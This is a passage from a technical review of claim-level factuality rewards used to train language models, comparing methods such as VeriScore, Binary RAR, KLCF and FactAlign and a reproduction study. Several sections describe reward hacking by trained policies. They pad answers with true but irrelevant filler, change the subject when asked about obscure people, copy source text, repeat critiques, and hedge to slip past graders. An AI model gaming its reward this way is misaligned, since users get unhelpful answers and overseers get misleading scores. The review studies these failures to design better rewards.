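B now wins without a separate relevance bonus, because off-topic and very general claims match nothing on the list. The one-claim answer still does surprisingly well because two of the three scores are averages, which a single safe claim can push to 1. With weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, which the paper also tries, A falls to 0.640 and C overtakes it at 0.707. In the experiments, putting more weight on truthfulness raises precision but lowers recall.

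KLCF scores a claim outside the checklist as plain precision would, but with the learned score in place of a verdict, so the claim helps if its score is above the answer's current average. A claim that matches a checklist item not yet covered is scored the same way and also raises recall. The policy therefore gets the most reward by reliably stating what the starting model could already say in some of its eight attempts. A true fact that never appeared in those attempts, or that Wikipedia lacks, adds nothing to recall. The paper presents this as deliberate, since the aim is to make a model express what it has learned, not to teach it new facts.

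KLCF also does its searching before training. Preparation took about 20 hours, but scoring an answer then took 2.0 seconds with parallel calls, compared with 10.9 seconds for VeriScore in the same test.

### Answer pairs collected in advance, or live scoring

Training can use an answer's score from these formulas at several points. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) did all the scoring before training. Their model wrote several answers to each instruction that called for facts, and a checker computed the share of correct facts in each answer. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a pair, unless they differed too much in how well they followed the instruction. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trained the model to make the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one, compared with the reference model.

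A pair keeps much less information than the scores behind it. If four biographies score 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, DPO uses only the first and the last, and ignores the size of the gap between them. The model can also learn from an accidental difference between the two answers, such as length. Accurate answers tend to be shorter because they leave out false statements, so a model trained on such pairs may just learn to write less. When Chen and colleagues built pairs for comparison with their live method, they accepted only pairs that differed in length by no more than about 10% and in precision by more than 0.1.

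The answers in the pairs also need to come from the model itself. In a pilot study with Llama-2 7B, Lin and colleagues used biographies written with the help of retrieved documents as the preferred answers. These were more accurate than the model's own biographies, but training on them made the model hallucinate more, probably because it was trained to state facts it hadn't learned.

Even pairs built from a model's own answers go out of date, because after some training the policy writes different answers and makes different mistakes, and the old pairs contain no verdicts on them. *FactAlign* reduces this problem by collecting fresh answers for each of its three rounds of training. GRPO removes it by scoring every answer as the current policy produces it. Speed matters so much in this *live scoring* (usually called "online" training, as opposed to "offline") because training has to wait for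 each score. Chen and colleagues sampled ten answers per prompt for their pairs and only four for GRPO, so the pairs needed more checks in total, but those checks could run at any pace.

Live scoring also lets the policy earn a reward for any new answer that the checker wrongly accepts, and such answers can then become more common. Training on fixed pairs gives no feedback on tricks that are absent from the collected answers. Live scoring can also catch new mistakes, so its net effect depends on the checker. Amatya and colleagues trained one small model with both kinds of method and found that the choice made little difference, although their run of Chen and colleagues' method was short.

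### Rewards for single sentences

Rewarding a good answer as a whole also reinforces any false statements in it. *FactAlign* therefore labels individual sentences as well as whole answers. It builds on Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), a training method that needs only a "desirable" or "undesirable" label for each text, which suits sentences because they rarely come in comparable pairs. A sentence counts as desirable only if all its claims are supported, and sentence labels have twice the weight of whole-answer labels. An answer counts as desirable if its F1@100 exceeds 0.75, so even an answer with no errors needs more than 60 claims to qualify.

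Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, use sentence verdicts in GRPO. Their method, FSPO (factuality-aware step-wise policy optimization), scores the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. Each training question comes with a known answer and relevant Wikipedia passages. A checker gives each sentence of the reasoning +1 if the passages imply it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise, as with remarks such as "Wait". The reward is the average of these scores, plus 1 if the final answer is correct.

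GRPO turns the reward into an advantage, and FSPO then adjusts it sentence by sentence. In an answer with a positive advantage, the tokens of a contradicted sentence get the negative of that advantage. In an answer with a negative advantage, the tokens of a supported sentence get a positive one. All other tokens keep the original advantage. If the best of the four biographies in the first section had an advantage of +1.34, a sentence with a contradicted birth date would get −1.34 and become less likely, while the rest of the text would become more likely.

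The size of the correction does not depend on how serious the error is. A false sentence is penalized strongly in an outstanding answer and hardly at all in an average one. If the advantage is exactly zero, reversing its sign does nothing, although averaging the sentence scores makes exact ties less common. A supported sentence in a poor answer also becomes more likely, whether or not it helped solve the problem.

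*FARCA* (2026) likewise rewards the facts in a model's reasoning, using an average of their reliability-weighted scores. But reasoning often includes guesses that the model later corrects. When Wang and colleagues had their grader check every claim in the reasoning, results improved on questions with a reference text but got worse on LongFact, a set of open-ended factual questions. They suspect that the grader mistook abandoned guesses for final claims. For most of their experiments, they had the policy condense its reasoning into a short summary and checked that instead.

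## What claim-level rewards have gained in factual accuracy

Several groups report large gains in factual accuracy from training open models on the rewards described above, but a later attempt to reproduce five training methods on one small model found almost no gain. Precision alone favours short answers, so interpreting each result also requires knowing how many supported claims the answers still contain and how often a judge prefers them to the answers from before training.

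### Llama-3.1-8B trained on checked claims

Chen and colleagues needed training questions that people might really ask and that depend on facts. A language model could not reliably pick such questions out of a large collection of chatbot conversations, so they had Llama 4 write about 7,000 new ones, such as how barriers keep seawater out of coastal groundwater. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer 3,000 of these ten times each, writing out its reasoning first, and then trained it to imitate its most precise answer to each question. After this supervised stage, they trained it on the other 4,000 questions with either DPO or GRPO.

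The evaluation used six sets of questions that call for long answers. VeriScore counted the claims, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer was better than the untrained model's.

| Model | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate against the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Supervised stage only | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Supervised stage, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
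| Supervised stage, then GRPO | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Nearly half of the 23-point gain came from the supervised stage, which also cost the answers a quarter of their supported claims. GRPO won those back and more. (The untrained model's results on the six sets actually average 24.1 supported claims, which would make the overall increase 20% instead of the reported 23%.)

DPO reached almost the same precision as GRPO, so the case for live scoring depends on the level of detail in the answers and on GPT-4o's preferences. But the comparison is confounded, because Chen and colleagues chose the DPO pairs for precision, while the GRPO reward also included the relevance bonus. Without the bonus, GRPO's win rate was 43.5%, so the bonus accounts for about two thirds of GRPO's lead over DPO.

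Two sample answers about Bellevue Hospital in New York illustrate the change. The untrained model listed the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine among the hospital's psychiatrists, invented a founder and an exact founding date, and gave a figure for the emergency department's annual visits. The trained model gave only a founding year, named no founder, and described the emergency department as one of the city's busiest. It also wrote several sentences with little content, such as one saying that the hospital's history reflects the evolution of psychiatric care.

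Reasoning before answering does not by itself explain the gain. On the same six sets, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had lower precision than DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart that answers directly (44.7% compared with 55.0%). QwQ-32B scored 38.3%, compared with 51.4% for its counterpart, Qwen 2.5 32B. Chen and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics and code taught these models to reason without teaching them to be careful about facts.

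The most striking improvement, and the hardest to take at face value, was on Factory-Hard, a set of difficult questions that people had checked by hand. The trained Llama's precision rose from 22.2% to 54.8%, and its supported claims rose from 7.8 to 20.2 per answer. DeepSeek-V3, with more than eighty times as many parameters, had 22.3% precision and 10.9 supported claims per answer. The small model is unlikely to know more about these subjects than the large one, so training must have changed which claims it makes. Leaving out doubtful claims would raise precision but wouldn't more than double the number of supported ones, so the model probably also learned to write more statements that are easy to confirm. GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers on this set only 47.1% of the time.

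### Qwen3 trained on an all-or-nothing reward

Chen, Asai and colleagues trained two small open reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, with Binary RAR, their all-or-nothing reward. The training questions came from real conversations with chatbots, and GPT-4.1 selected the ones with checkable answers. For comparison, they trained the same models with other methods, including GRPO with a VeriScore reward.

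They measured hallucination in long answers on biographies and on WildHallucination, another set of questions about named subjects. GPT-4.1 extracted the claims and GPT-4.1-mini checked them, so neither model had served as a grader in training. AlpacaEval measures the general quality of chat answers, as rated by a judge model. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

| Training | Hallucination rate, biographies | Hallucination rate, WildHallucination | Average | AlpacaEval |
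|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 47.6% | 61.9% | 54.7 |
| DPO on VeriScore pairs | 66.9% | 39.8% | 53.4% | 53.0 |
| GRPO, overall quality rating | 80.4% | 50.3% | 65.4% | 55.0 |
| GRPO, VeriScore | 51.7% | 29.5% | 40.6% | 42.2 |
| GRPO, Binary RAR | 45.8% | 29.2% | 37.5% | 53.9 |

Binary RAR and VeriScore both cut hallucination by more than 20 points on average, and the small difference between them comes almost entirely from the biographies. On AlpacaEval, the model's score fell by less than a point with Binary RAR but by 12.5 points with VeriScore. The accuracy gap between the two methods was wider for the smaller model, whose average hallucination rate fell from 66.2% to 37.7% with Binary RAR and to 46.9% with VeriScore.

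On biographies, Qwen3-8B became more accurate by making fewer claims. The average number of claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct ones fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so almost all the claims it dropped were incorrect. The model had not learned new facts, either. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, it answered 20.2% correctly before training and 20.6% afterwards when it had to guess.

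The AlpacaEval comparison may overstate Binary RAR's advantage. Chen, Asai and colleagues stopped training if a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any of ten tests of general ability, including AlpacaEval. This rule made a large loss on these tests unlikely. The VeriScore model lost 23% on AlpacaEval, so either the rule did not apply to it or its first checkpoint was already past the limit. They also describe the VeriScore reward as counting only supported claims, without the relevance bonus that Chen and colleagues had added to prevent this kind of loss.

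The Binary RAR grader judges whole answers, so its success is better evidence for checking answers against documents than for splitting them into claims. The overall quality rating was also given to whole answers, but without documents, and training on it made hallucination slightly worse.

### Qwen2.5 trained on a checklist of known facts

KLCF combines a checklist of facts within the starting model's knowledge with a learned truthfulness score. Researchers at Baidu tested it on Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* reports training the 14-billion-parameter model on about 13,000 questions, with an average of eleven checklist items per question.

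The size of the gain depends heavily on the model that training starts from. The raw model has only been pretrained on text and answers using ten examples in the prompt. The distilled model has learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, and the instruct model is the ordinary chat version.

| Starting model (14B) | FActScore | LongWiki precision | LongFact precision | LongFact Recall@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
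| Raw | 46.8% → 61.2% | 43.5% → 55.2% | 68.5% → 70.4% | 0.61 → 0.78 |
| Distilled | 48.7% → 55.7% | 53.2% → 59.7% | 76.0% → 78.3% | 0.40 → 0.67 |
| Instruct | 61.1% → 65.0% | 54.8% → 58.0% | 78.8% → 80.8% | 0.41 → 0.69 |

FActScore here is precision on biographies, and Recall@64 is the number of supported claims divided by 64, capped at 1. The raw model's 14-point gain in FActScore only brings it level with the instruct model before KLCF. The raw 7B and 32B models gained more, about 18 and 19 points, but ordinary instruction training might have produced most of those gains too.

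For the instruct model, which is closest to what people use, KLCF raised precision by only two to four points but raised recall much more. A Recall@64 of 0.41 corresponds to at least 26 supported claims per answer, and 0.69 to at least 44. GPT-4.1 preferred the new LongFact answers in 97.6% of comparisons, but it was instructed to rank answers by factuality and comprehensiveness, so longer answers had an advantage.

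KLCF's distinctive benefit is higher recall. When the Baidu researchers trained the distilled model with FActScore as the reward, it reached 57.6% on FActScore and 64.7% precision on LongWiki, both better than with KLCF. But its recall on LongWiki fell from 0.50 to 0.47, while KLCF raised it to 0.66. Adding a term for the number of claims to the FActScore reward brought recall to 0.62, so the checklist seems useful but not essential.

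The FActScore and Factory tests took their evidence from a local copy of Wikipedia, and the FActScore tests used the same index that the researchers had used to build the checklists. Some of the gain there may reflect a better match with that source. But the instruct model's precision also rose by about three points on LongWiki, which uses its own collection of documents.

### Five methods on one small model

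In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent comparison of such methods. They reproduced FLAME, FactAlign, Chen and colleagues' method, and two methods designed mainly for short questions with known answers, KnowRL and FAITH. KnowRL uses GRPO to reward correct answers, admissions of ignorance and accurate reasoning. FAITH estimates whether the model knows an answer, writes that estimate into the prompt and uses it in the reward. The comparison did not include Binary RAR or KLCF.

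Amatya and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method and ran VeriScore on biographies and on Alpaca-Fact, a set of everyday instructions that call for facts.

| Training | Biographies: supported claims | Biographies: precision | Alpaca-Fact: supported claims | Alpaca-Fact: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 35.1% | 19.9 | 61.8% |
| FLAME | 10.6 | 33.8% | 18.2 | 62.1% |
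| FactAlign | 11.7 | 34.3% | 18.1 | 59.8% |
| KnowRL | 11.3 | 28.1% | 20.8 | 58.2% |
| Chen and colleagues' method | 10.1 | 34.2% | 17.6 | 62.4% |
| FAITH | 0.4 | 37.4% | 0.1 | 10.1% |

No method significantly improved precision on either set. Chen and colleagues' method significantly improved one score, which combines precision with recall after off-topic claims are removed. That score rose from 0.325 to 0.342 on biographies, but the gain was no longer significant when Amatya and colleagues changed the expected number of claims from 20 to 23. With off-topic claims removed, FAITH's precision on biographies did rise significantly, but only because its average biography had shrunk from 274 words to three.

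The same policies also answered short questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. Chen and colleagues' method lowered accuracy there from 41.6% to 23.1%. The supervised stage alone had already lowered it to 23.6%, so the claim-level reward was not the cause. Chen and colleagues had tested only long answers, which wouldn't show this kind of loss.

Amatya and colleagues also tried to repeat each result in its original setting, where two older methods did better. They retrained FLAME at its full size of 70 billion parameters, and its precision on biographies was 2.6 points higher than that of ordinary instruction training, less than the published advantage of 5.6 points. Its win rate on AlpacaEval was 37.7%, below the 51.2% that Lin and colleagues reported. FactAlign's released model made 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones than its starting model. When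 Amatya and colleagues retrained a smaller model with FactAlign, leaving out part of the training data, its score fell.

### How much of the null result survives its limits

Amatya and colleagues ran each training method only once, so the variation between runs is unknown, and differences of a point or two between rows of the table mean little. But their tests did detect KnowRL's seven-point loss on biographies, so they would very likely have detected a gain as large as the 21 points that Chen and colleagues report on their own biography test.

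The more serious limit is that the models trained very little. Amatya and colleagues ran 400 steps of GRPO, compared with about 3,700 in Chen and colleagues' run. They also froze the original model and trained only adapters, which are small sets of added parameters. Adapters usually need a higher learning rate than full training, but the reproduction kept Chen and colleagues' rate of one millionth. The average reward rose by only 0.014 over the 400 steps, although single batches fluctuated by as much as 0.9. Because the reward had barely begun to rise, the test scores can't show how a higher reward affects accuracy. Amatya and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the run as a test of a tenth of the training budget.

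FLAME's run on the shared model was at a disadvantage for a different reason. FLAME is meant to train a model on that model's own answers to factual questions, but Amatya and colleagues reused answers from Llama-2 70B.

Short GRPO training can't fully explain the lack of gains, because Amatya and colleagues also found no gain from the supervised stage, which does not depend on the number of GRPO steps. That stage used Chen and colleagues' 3,000 examples.

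| Supervised stage alone | Biographies: before → after | Alpaca-Fact: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 25.9% → 36.5% | 60.2% → 70.1% |
| Amatya and colleagues | 35.1% → 35.3% | 61.8% → 61.6% |

On biographies, the two trained models are almost equally precise, but the two groups report different precision for the untrained Llama. On Alpaca-Fact, the untrained results agree and the trained ones differ. The adapters could explain the difference on Alpaca-Fact but not the one on biographies, which must come from how the two groups sampled or checked the answers. For instance, Chen and colleagues used 183 biographies and Amatya and colleagues used 490. It is hard to explain both differences with a single cause, and settling the matter would take another full-length run.

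Other experiments make it likely that training against a claim checker lowers the measured hallucination rate when the policy learns to earn the reward. Chen, Asai and colleagues' VeriScore baseline, which is close to an independent repetition with a different model, questions and evaluator, cut the rate by 21 points. The Baidu researchers got an improvement of eight or nine points from FActScore rewards, depending on the starting model. The reproduction's short runs therefore can't support the broad conclusion that such methods do not make models more factual.

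Some narrower conclusions still hold. A scaled-down version of Chen and colleagues' recipe, with adapters and a few hundred training steps, is unlikely to achieve much. In the form tested, KnowRL and FAITH don't carry over to long answers. Both visibly changed the model's behaviour, but neither made its long answers more useful. Judging by the independent results for FLAME and FactAlign, the older offline methods are likely to gain a few points. Every gain reported so far was measured by automatic checkers. Chen and colleagues had no people verify their trained model's answers because of the cost, they say.

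### What OpenAI reports about GPT-5

Experiments on open research models are weak evidence of how companies train the models they sell. OpenAI writes in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that one focus of GPT-5's training was reducing factual hallucinations, both when the model searches the web and when it relies on memory. OpenAI also describes checking answers claim by claim, but as a way to evaluate the finished models.

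One of its tests used questions typical of ChatGPT's real traffic. A grading model with web access looked for minor and major errors in the answers, and people independently judged the claims it had extracted. They agreed with the grader 75% of the time. *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart that accompanies the system card, gives the results:

| Model | Claims with an error | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
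|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |

Both GPT-5 models made fewer errors than their predecessors but also stated slightly fewer correct facts. These error rates aren't comparable with the hallucination rates above, which include every claim a checker could not confirm.

A second test used LongFact questions and requests for biographies. OpenAI had o3 list the claims relevant to each question, then check them in batches of ten with a browser and mark each as true, false or unsure. OpenAI reports that gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3, both with and without web access.

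The improvement could come from claim-level rewards, better training data or something else, and OpenAI's account of it doesn't specify the reward. In the same document, OpenAI does state that it scored answers for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, and used the scores as a reward in training.

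## Padding answers with true claims that do not help

A policy can raise its factual precision without correcting a single error, by adding statements that are almost certain to pass. Suppose it adds three sentences to the text about the invented botanist Anna Keller:

> The Caucasus lies between the Black Sea and the Caspian Sea. Anna Keller was a human being. Anna Keller took part in a journey to the Caucasus.

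All three sentences are true, but none helps a reader who asked for Keller's biography. The one about the two seas is irrelevant, the one calling Keller a human being is trivial, and the one about the journey repeats earlier text. A *filler claim* is a true claim that does not help answer the question.

A claim checker credits true claims even when they are irrelevant, repeated or trivial, because its verifying model receives only one claim and the search results for it. Isolating a claim makes it easy to check, but the model would need the question to detect an irrelevant claim, the rest of the answer to detect a repeated one, and information about what the reader already takes for granted to detect a trivial one.

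The gain from padding can be large. If 14 of an answer's 20 claims are supported, its smoothed precision S/(T + 1) is 14/21, or 0.67. Adding ten supported filler claims raises it to 24/31, or 0.77. Correcting two of the six unsupported claims instead would raise it slightly less, to 16/21, or 0.76.

### "Who is Leon Wildes?"

Chen and colleagues saw this happen in early experiments. When asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", their policy answered that Wildes was an immigration attorney, that details of the attorney's work were not readily available, and that it could say more about immigration law. It then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The checker scored the answer as detailed and precise, although almost none of it was about Wildes. Chen and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, a policy could recite the same Wikipedia article in reply to every question.

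To find out which parts of the reward prevent this, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different combinations of the precision, detail (weight λ) and relevance (weight μ) terms. Win rates are again against the untrained model, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
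| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Of the five models, GPT-4o least liked the answers of the one trained for precision and detail, even though that model had the highest precision and more supported claims than all but one of the others. The rise in precision is itself suspicious, because a reward for detail encourages the model to risk more doubtful claims, which should lower precision. Chen and colleagues looked at the answers and found more general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question.

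Replacing the detail term with the relevance bonus lowered precision by six points and raised the win rate by more than 17 points. Some of that rise is unsurprising, because the bonus depends on a comparison with the starting model's answer and the test uses nearly the same comparison with a stronger judge. But that overlap can't explain why the win rate fell below 50% when the reward had no such bonus.

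With the heavier detail weight, the problem returned despite the bonus. The policy made 88% more supported claims than the untrained model, but GPT-4o chose its answers only 45.7% of the time. In the four-answer example above, the off-topic answer C overtook the useful answer B at the same weight.

### How often filler occurs

The win rate reflects every quality of an answer, so it can't measure how much filler the answer contains. Amatya and colleagues had a language model label each claim as relevant or irrelevant to the prompt. They use "filler" more narrowly, for claims that are supported but irrelevant. Each model that wrote answers of normal length included at least one such claim in 178 to 223 of its 490 biographies.

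The biographies with more filler also received more reward under Chen and colleagues' formula. Some of the highest rewards went to answers that changed the subject. When asked about Diego Suarez, a garden designer, the policy wrote that it had no information and then explained what garden designers do, which received 0.93 for precision. When asked for the biography of a humorist called Shaolin, it gave facts about the Shaolin Temple and received 0.84. When asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, it described the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa instead and received 0.67.

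Those three answers come from a run without the relevance bonus, but including it would have changed little. In a second run with the full reward, the judge preferred the policy's answer in about a third of cases, so the bonus contributed only 0.03 to a mean reward of about 0.3. Even with the whole bonus of 0.1, an average answer would earn less than half as much as the one about garden designers. When asked about an obscure person, the policy gets far more reward by changing the subject than by attempting the biography. A larger bonus might reverse this, but would also give more weight to the judge's preferences.

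These results show that the reward favours filler. They don't show that training increased it. In Amatya and colleagues' version of the method, 36% of biographies contained irrelevant supported claims, which is at the bottom of the range for the models they compared. Their training was short and hardly raised the reward, so the policy had little chance to learn the trick. The untrained model padded its answers too, as the fall in precision shows when irrelevant claims no longer count:

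| Model | Biographies: precision before → after filtering | Alpaca-Fact: precision before → after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Llama | 35.1% → 28.3% | 61.8% → 49.1% |
| Chen and colleagues' method | 34.2% → 30.1% | 62.4% → 47.1% |

The filter lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on everyday instructions for all the models that wrote long answers. The trained model lost less precision than the untrained one on biographies but more on everyday instructions.

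However, the filter removes too much. In the audit of 300 claims described earlier, the two annotators also judged relevance. Where they agreed with each other, they judged 99% of the claims the filter had kept to be relevant, but also 45% of those it had removed, even though the instructions told them to choose "irrelevant" when unsure. If that share holds generally, the real losses are closer to 2 to 4 points on biographies and 6 to 8 on everyday instructions. SAFE's older relevance test had the same fault. A reward built on such a filter would withhold credit from useful background as well as padding.

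### Choosing which claims to check

A filter can also remove trivial and repeated claims. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds a step between extraction and checking that selects which claims to count. It starts from a list of statements that are true of almost any subject of the same kind, such as "X is a person" or "X exists". A small language model estimates the probability of each extracted claim given these statements. The claim's weight is the negative logarithm of that probability, so a claim with a probability of 0.95 weighs 0.05 and one with a probability of 0.01 weighs 4.6. CORE drops claims that follow directly from the general statements. It then chooses the set with the highest total weight in which no claim implies another, and sends only this set to the checker.

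In the Keller text, this would remove "Anna Keller was a human being" and keep only one of the two claims about the journey. The sentence about the Black Sea would stay, because it isn't obvious from Keller being a person and doesn't repeat another claim. The facts about immigration law in the Wildes answer would stay for the same reason. To catch irrelevant claims, CORE uses a separate yes-or-no verdict from a language model, and that model may make the same mistakes as the filter in the audit.

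Jiang and colleagues tested CORE on models they had trained to write bad biographies. Some of the models generated obvious claims and others generated the same claims repeatedly.

| Biographies written by | FActScore | FActScore with CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ordinary answers | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral-7B, trained to state the obvious | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral-7B, trained to repeat itself | 78.0% | 21.9% |
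| GPT-2, trained to state the obvious | 82.2% | 0.7% |

GPT-2 is a far weaker model than Mistral-7B, but its statements of the obvious scored 28 points higher than Mistral's ordinary biographies. Under CORE, Mistral's biographies scored higher. In another test, Jiang and colleagues took accurate biographies, made about half of the supported claims false and appended sentences from the bad models. With enough of these sentences, the corrupted biographies scored higher than the clean ones under FActScore, but never under CORE.

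The selection also lowers the scores of ordinary answers, from 83.4% to 71.3% on medical questions checked with SAFE. The dropped claims have no human labels, so it is unclear how many of them should have been dropped. Jiang and colleagues used CORE only to measure answers. A policy trained against it could also learn which claims CORE's small models misjudge, and they acknowledge that CORE can't guard against every way of inflating the score.

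### All-or-nothing scoring and length penalties

Under an all-or-nothing reward such as Binary RAR, true claims can't make up for a false one, so adding filler never raises the reward. Chen, Asai and colleagues also tried rewarding the share of claims that the retrieved documents didn't contradict. They hoped this would be less sensitive to poor searches, since all answers would receive the same reward if the documents were irrelevant. But the policy learned to produce correct but less relevant statements, and its AlpacaEval score fell.

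They also tried turning VeriScore into a binary reward, which was 1 if the score reached one half and 0 otherwise. This lowered answer quality too, which they attribute to VeriScore's sensitivity to style. Padding could have contributed, because an answer with 8 of 20 claims supported can reach one half by adding four supported filler claims. Binary RAR's protection therefore comes from giving 0 to any answer with a contradiction, not simply from using a binary reward.

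Even so, Binary RAR does not reward relevance. A list of correct facts about immigration law would pass, so the policy can still improve its chances of passing by replacing claims about Wildes that might be wrong with safer claims about the law. Only the KL penalty discourages this or keeps the answers from getting shorter.

Another option is a length penalty, which *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* includes in its reward to favour concise answers that are dense with information. This penalises filler, but it penalises an equally long and useful explanation just as much. Density is also a poor guide to quality. When Amatya and colleagues retrained a small model, gemma-2b, with FactAlign, its answers became shorter, the share that repeated a sentence at least three times fell from 33% to 19%, and the number of claims per 100 words rose from 7.7 to 10.0. But unsupported claims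 grew faster than supported ones, and the model's score fell.

### Filters inside the training reward

Two groups have since built such filters into the reward itself. In *Baichuan-M3*, Dou, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a medical model with 235 billion parameters, far larger than the other models in this section. Its reward combines a rubric score with a penalty equal to the share of claims that a checker refutes or can't settle. They note that a policy can shrink this share by adding many correct statements of little value, so they change the penalty in two ways. The grader groups claims with nearly the same meaning and counts each group once. It also weights each claim by its similarity to the closest sentence in the answer, so that errors in central statements should add more to the penalty than errors in marginal ones.

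The grouping should stop a model from diluting the penalty by repeating true claims. The weighting does less to discourage irrelevant claims than intended, because it compares each claim with the answer, not the question. An irrelevant fact about immigration law would get a high weight because it closely resembles the sentence it came from. If 4 of 20 equally weighted claims fail, the penalty is 0.2, and adding twenty different true but irrelevant claims would still halve it to 0.1. The rubric score therefore has to discourage off-topic material, and it also controls how heavily the penalty counts. Training with the factual penalty cut refuted claims from 4.7% to 2.5% and unsettled ones from 3.6% to 2.1%, while the score on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, fell from 66.2 to 65.1. This comparison tests the penalty as a whole, so it can't show how much the grouping or weighting helped.

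Models do repeat themselves when the reward allows it. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained to write critiques, which earned more reward the better they matched human ones. When the reward measured only how many of the human points it covered, the model wrote far too many critiques. A reward that also counted precision worked for longer, but late in training the model began repeating identical critiques. Its reward for the critiques rose while a separate reward for the final result fell. The fix was to tell the model that compared the critiques to look for repeated arguments first.

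A policy that answers from documents can also pad by copying them. Ramprasad and Wallace found that adding a random sentence from the source to an inaccurate summary often raised automatic scores as much as correcting the error did, although GPT-4o-mini, when grading the whole summary, was much less affected. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to answer questions from retrieved passages, rewarding the share of its sentences that the passages supported. That share rose from 87% to 99%, but the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14, and the proportion of copied text rose from 39% to 73%.

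Limiting copying led to other unhelpful behavior. A KL penalty kept copying at its original level, but the share of sentences that added nothing to the question rose from 22% to 29%, and refusals more than doubled. With a penalty on copying instead, that share reached 67%, and the policy declined to answer most questions.

Pham and colleagues therefore changed what earns credit. A sentence counts only if it passes three tests:

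- Less than half of it consists of word-for-word matches with the passages that are at least five words long.
- The checker does not accept it when given only the question as evidence. "The song was released" fails this test if the question is about a song.
- The passages support it.

Training then compares each sentence with all the other sentences sampled for the same question, so filler becomes less likely even if the answer as a whole does well. Across four open models with three to nine billion parameters and five sets of questions, the number of supported sentences in the policy's own words rose by a median of 46%, and the share of sentences in its own words that lacked support fell by a median of 38%. Two language models rated the answers about as good as those from before training, and people preferred the new answers in 22 of 75 comparisons and the old ones in 12.

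Before training, 28% of the sentences in Qwen3.5-9B's answers were empty. Training reduced this to 13% with Pham and colleagues' test for empty sentences and 19% without it, so the other changes account for much of the improvement. On one set of expert questions, however, removing the test raised the share of unsupported sentences from 3.7% to 7.5%.

None of the three tests compares a sentence with the rest of the answer, so a policy could still earn credit by repeating itself in new words. The reward also gives no credit for declining to answer. The trained models refused less often, even when the passages did not contain the answer. In those cases, the judge preferred the untrained model's refusal.

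## Vague claims, hedging and declining to answer

A policy that is uncertain when a botanist was born can give a specific year, write "in the early nineteenth century", say that the year may have been 1812, or decline to answer. A careful writer would choose according to how sure they were, but training reinforces whichever wording gets the most reward. That depends largely on how the grader treats statements it can't confirm or refute.

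### Three treatments of an unsettled claim

When a grader can't verify a claim, it can leave the claim out of the score, count it as unsupported, or accept it unless the evidence contradicts it. VeriScore leaves out unverifiable statements when it extracts claims, and it counts a claim as unsupported when the evidence is inconclusive. Binary RAR, from Chen, Asai and colleagues, accepts any claim that the retrieved pages don't contradict.

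The choice matters because inconclusive searches are common. Suppose an answer has 20 settled claims, 16 of them supported, so its smoothed precision S/(T + 1) is 0.762. The policy then adds another claim, which has a 55% chance of being supported and about a 3% chance of being contradicted, and is otherwise unsettled. These chances come from Song and colleagues' labelled sample.

| Treatment of unsettled claims | Expected reward with the extra claim | What the policy gains by writing |
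|---|---|---|
| Drop | 0.767 | claims whose errors are hard to find |
| Count as unsupported | 0.752 | only what a search will easily confirm |
| Let pass unless contradicted | 0.771 | anything that no source contradicts |

If the grader ignores claims that the evidence doesn't settle, adding a claim raises the expected reward when its chance of being supported, given that the evidence settles it, is above 0.762. Here that chance is 0.55/0.58, or about 0.95. Inventing a detail about an obscure person therefore carries little penalty, since usually no page mentions it. If the grader counts unsettled claims as supported, the invented detail gets the same reward as a documented fact. Counting them as unsupported discourages invention but also penalizes true facts recorded only in an archive.

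### A year or a period

Suppose VeriScore would accept the exact year with probability 0.5 and the vaguer period with probability 0.95. The policy could also write a phrase so vague that the extracting model finds no claim in it. In the last column, the reward is 1 if every claim is supported and 0 otherwise. An answer with 16 of 20 claims supported would already fail that test, so the last column is for a different answer that would pass 60% of the time if it didn't mention the birth.

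| Wording | Chance of passing | Smoothed precision | All-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "in 1812" | 0.50 | 0.750 | 0.30 |
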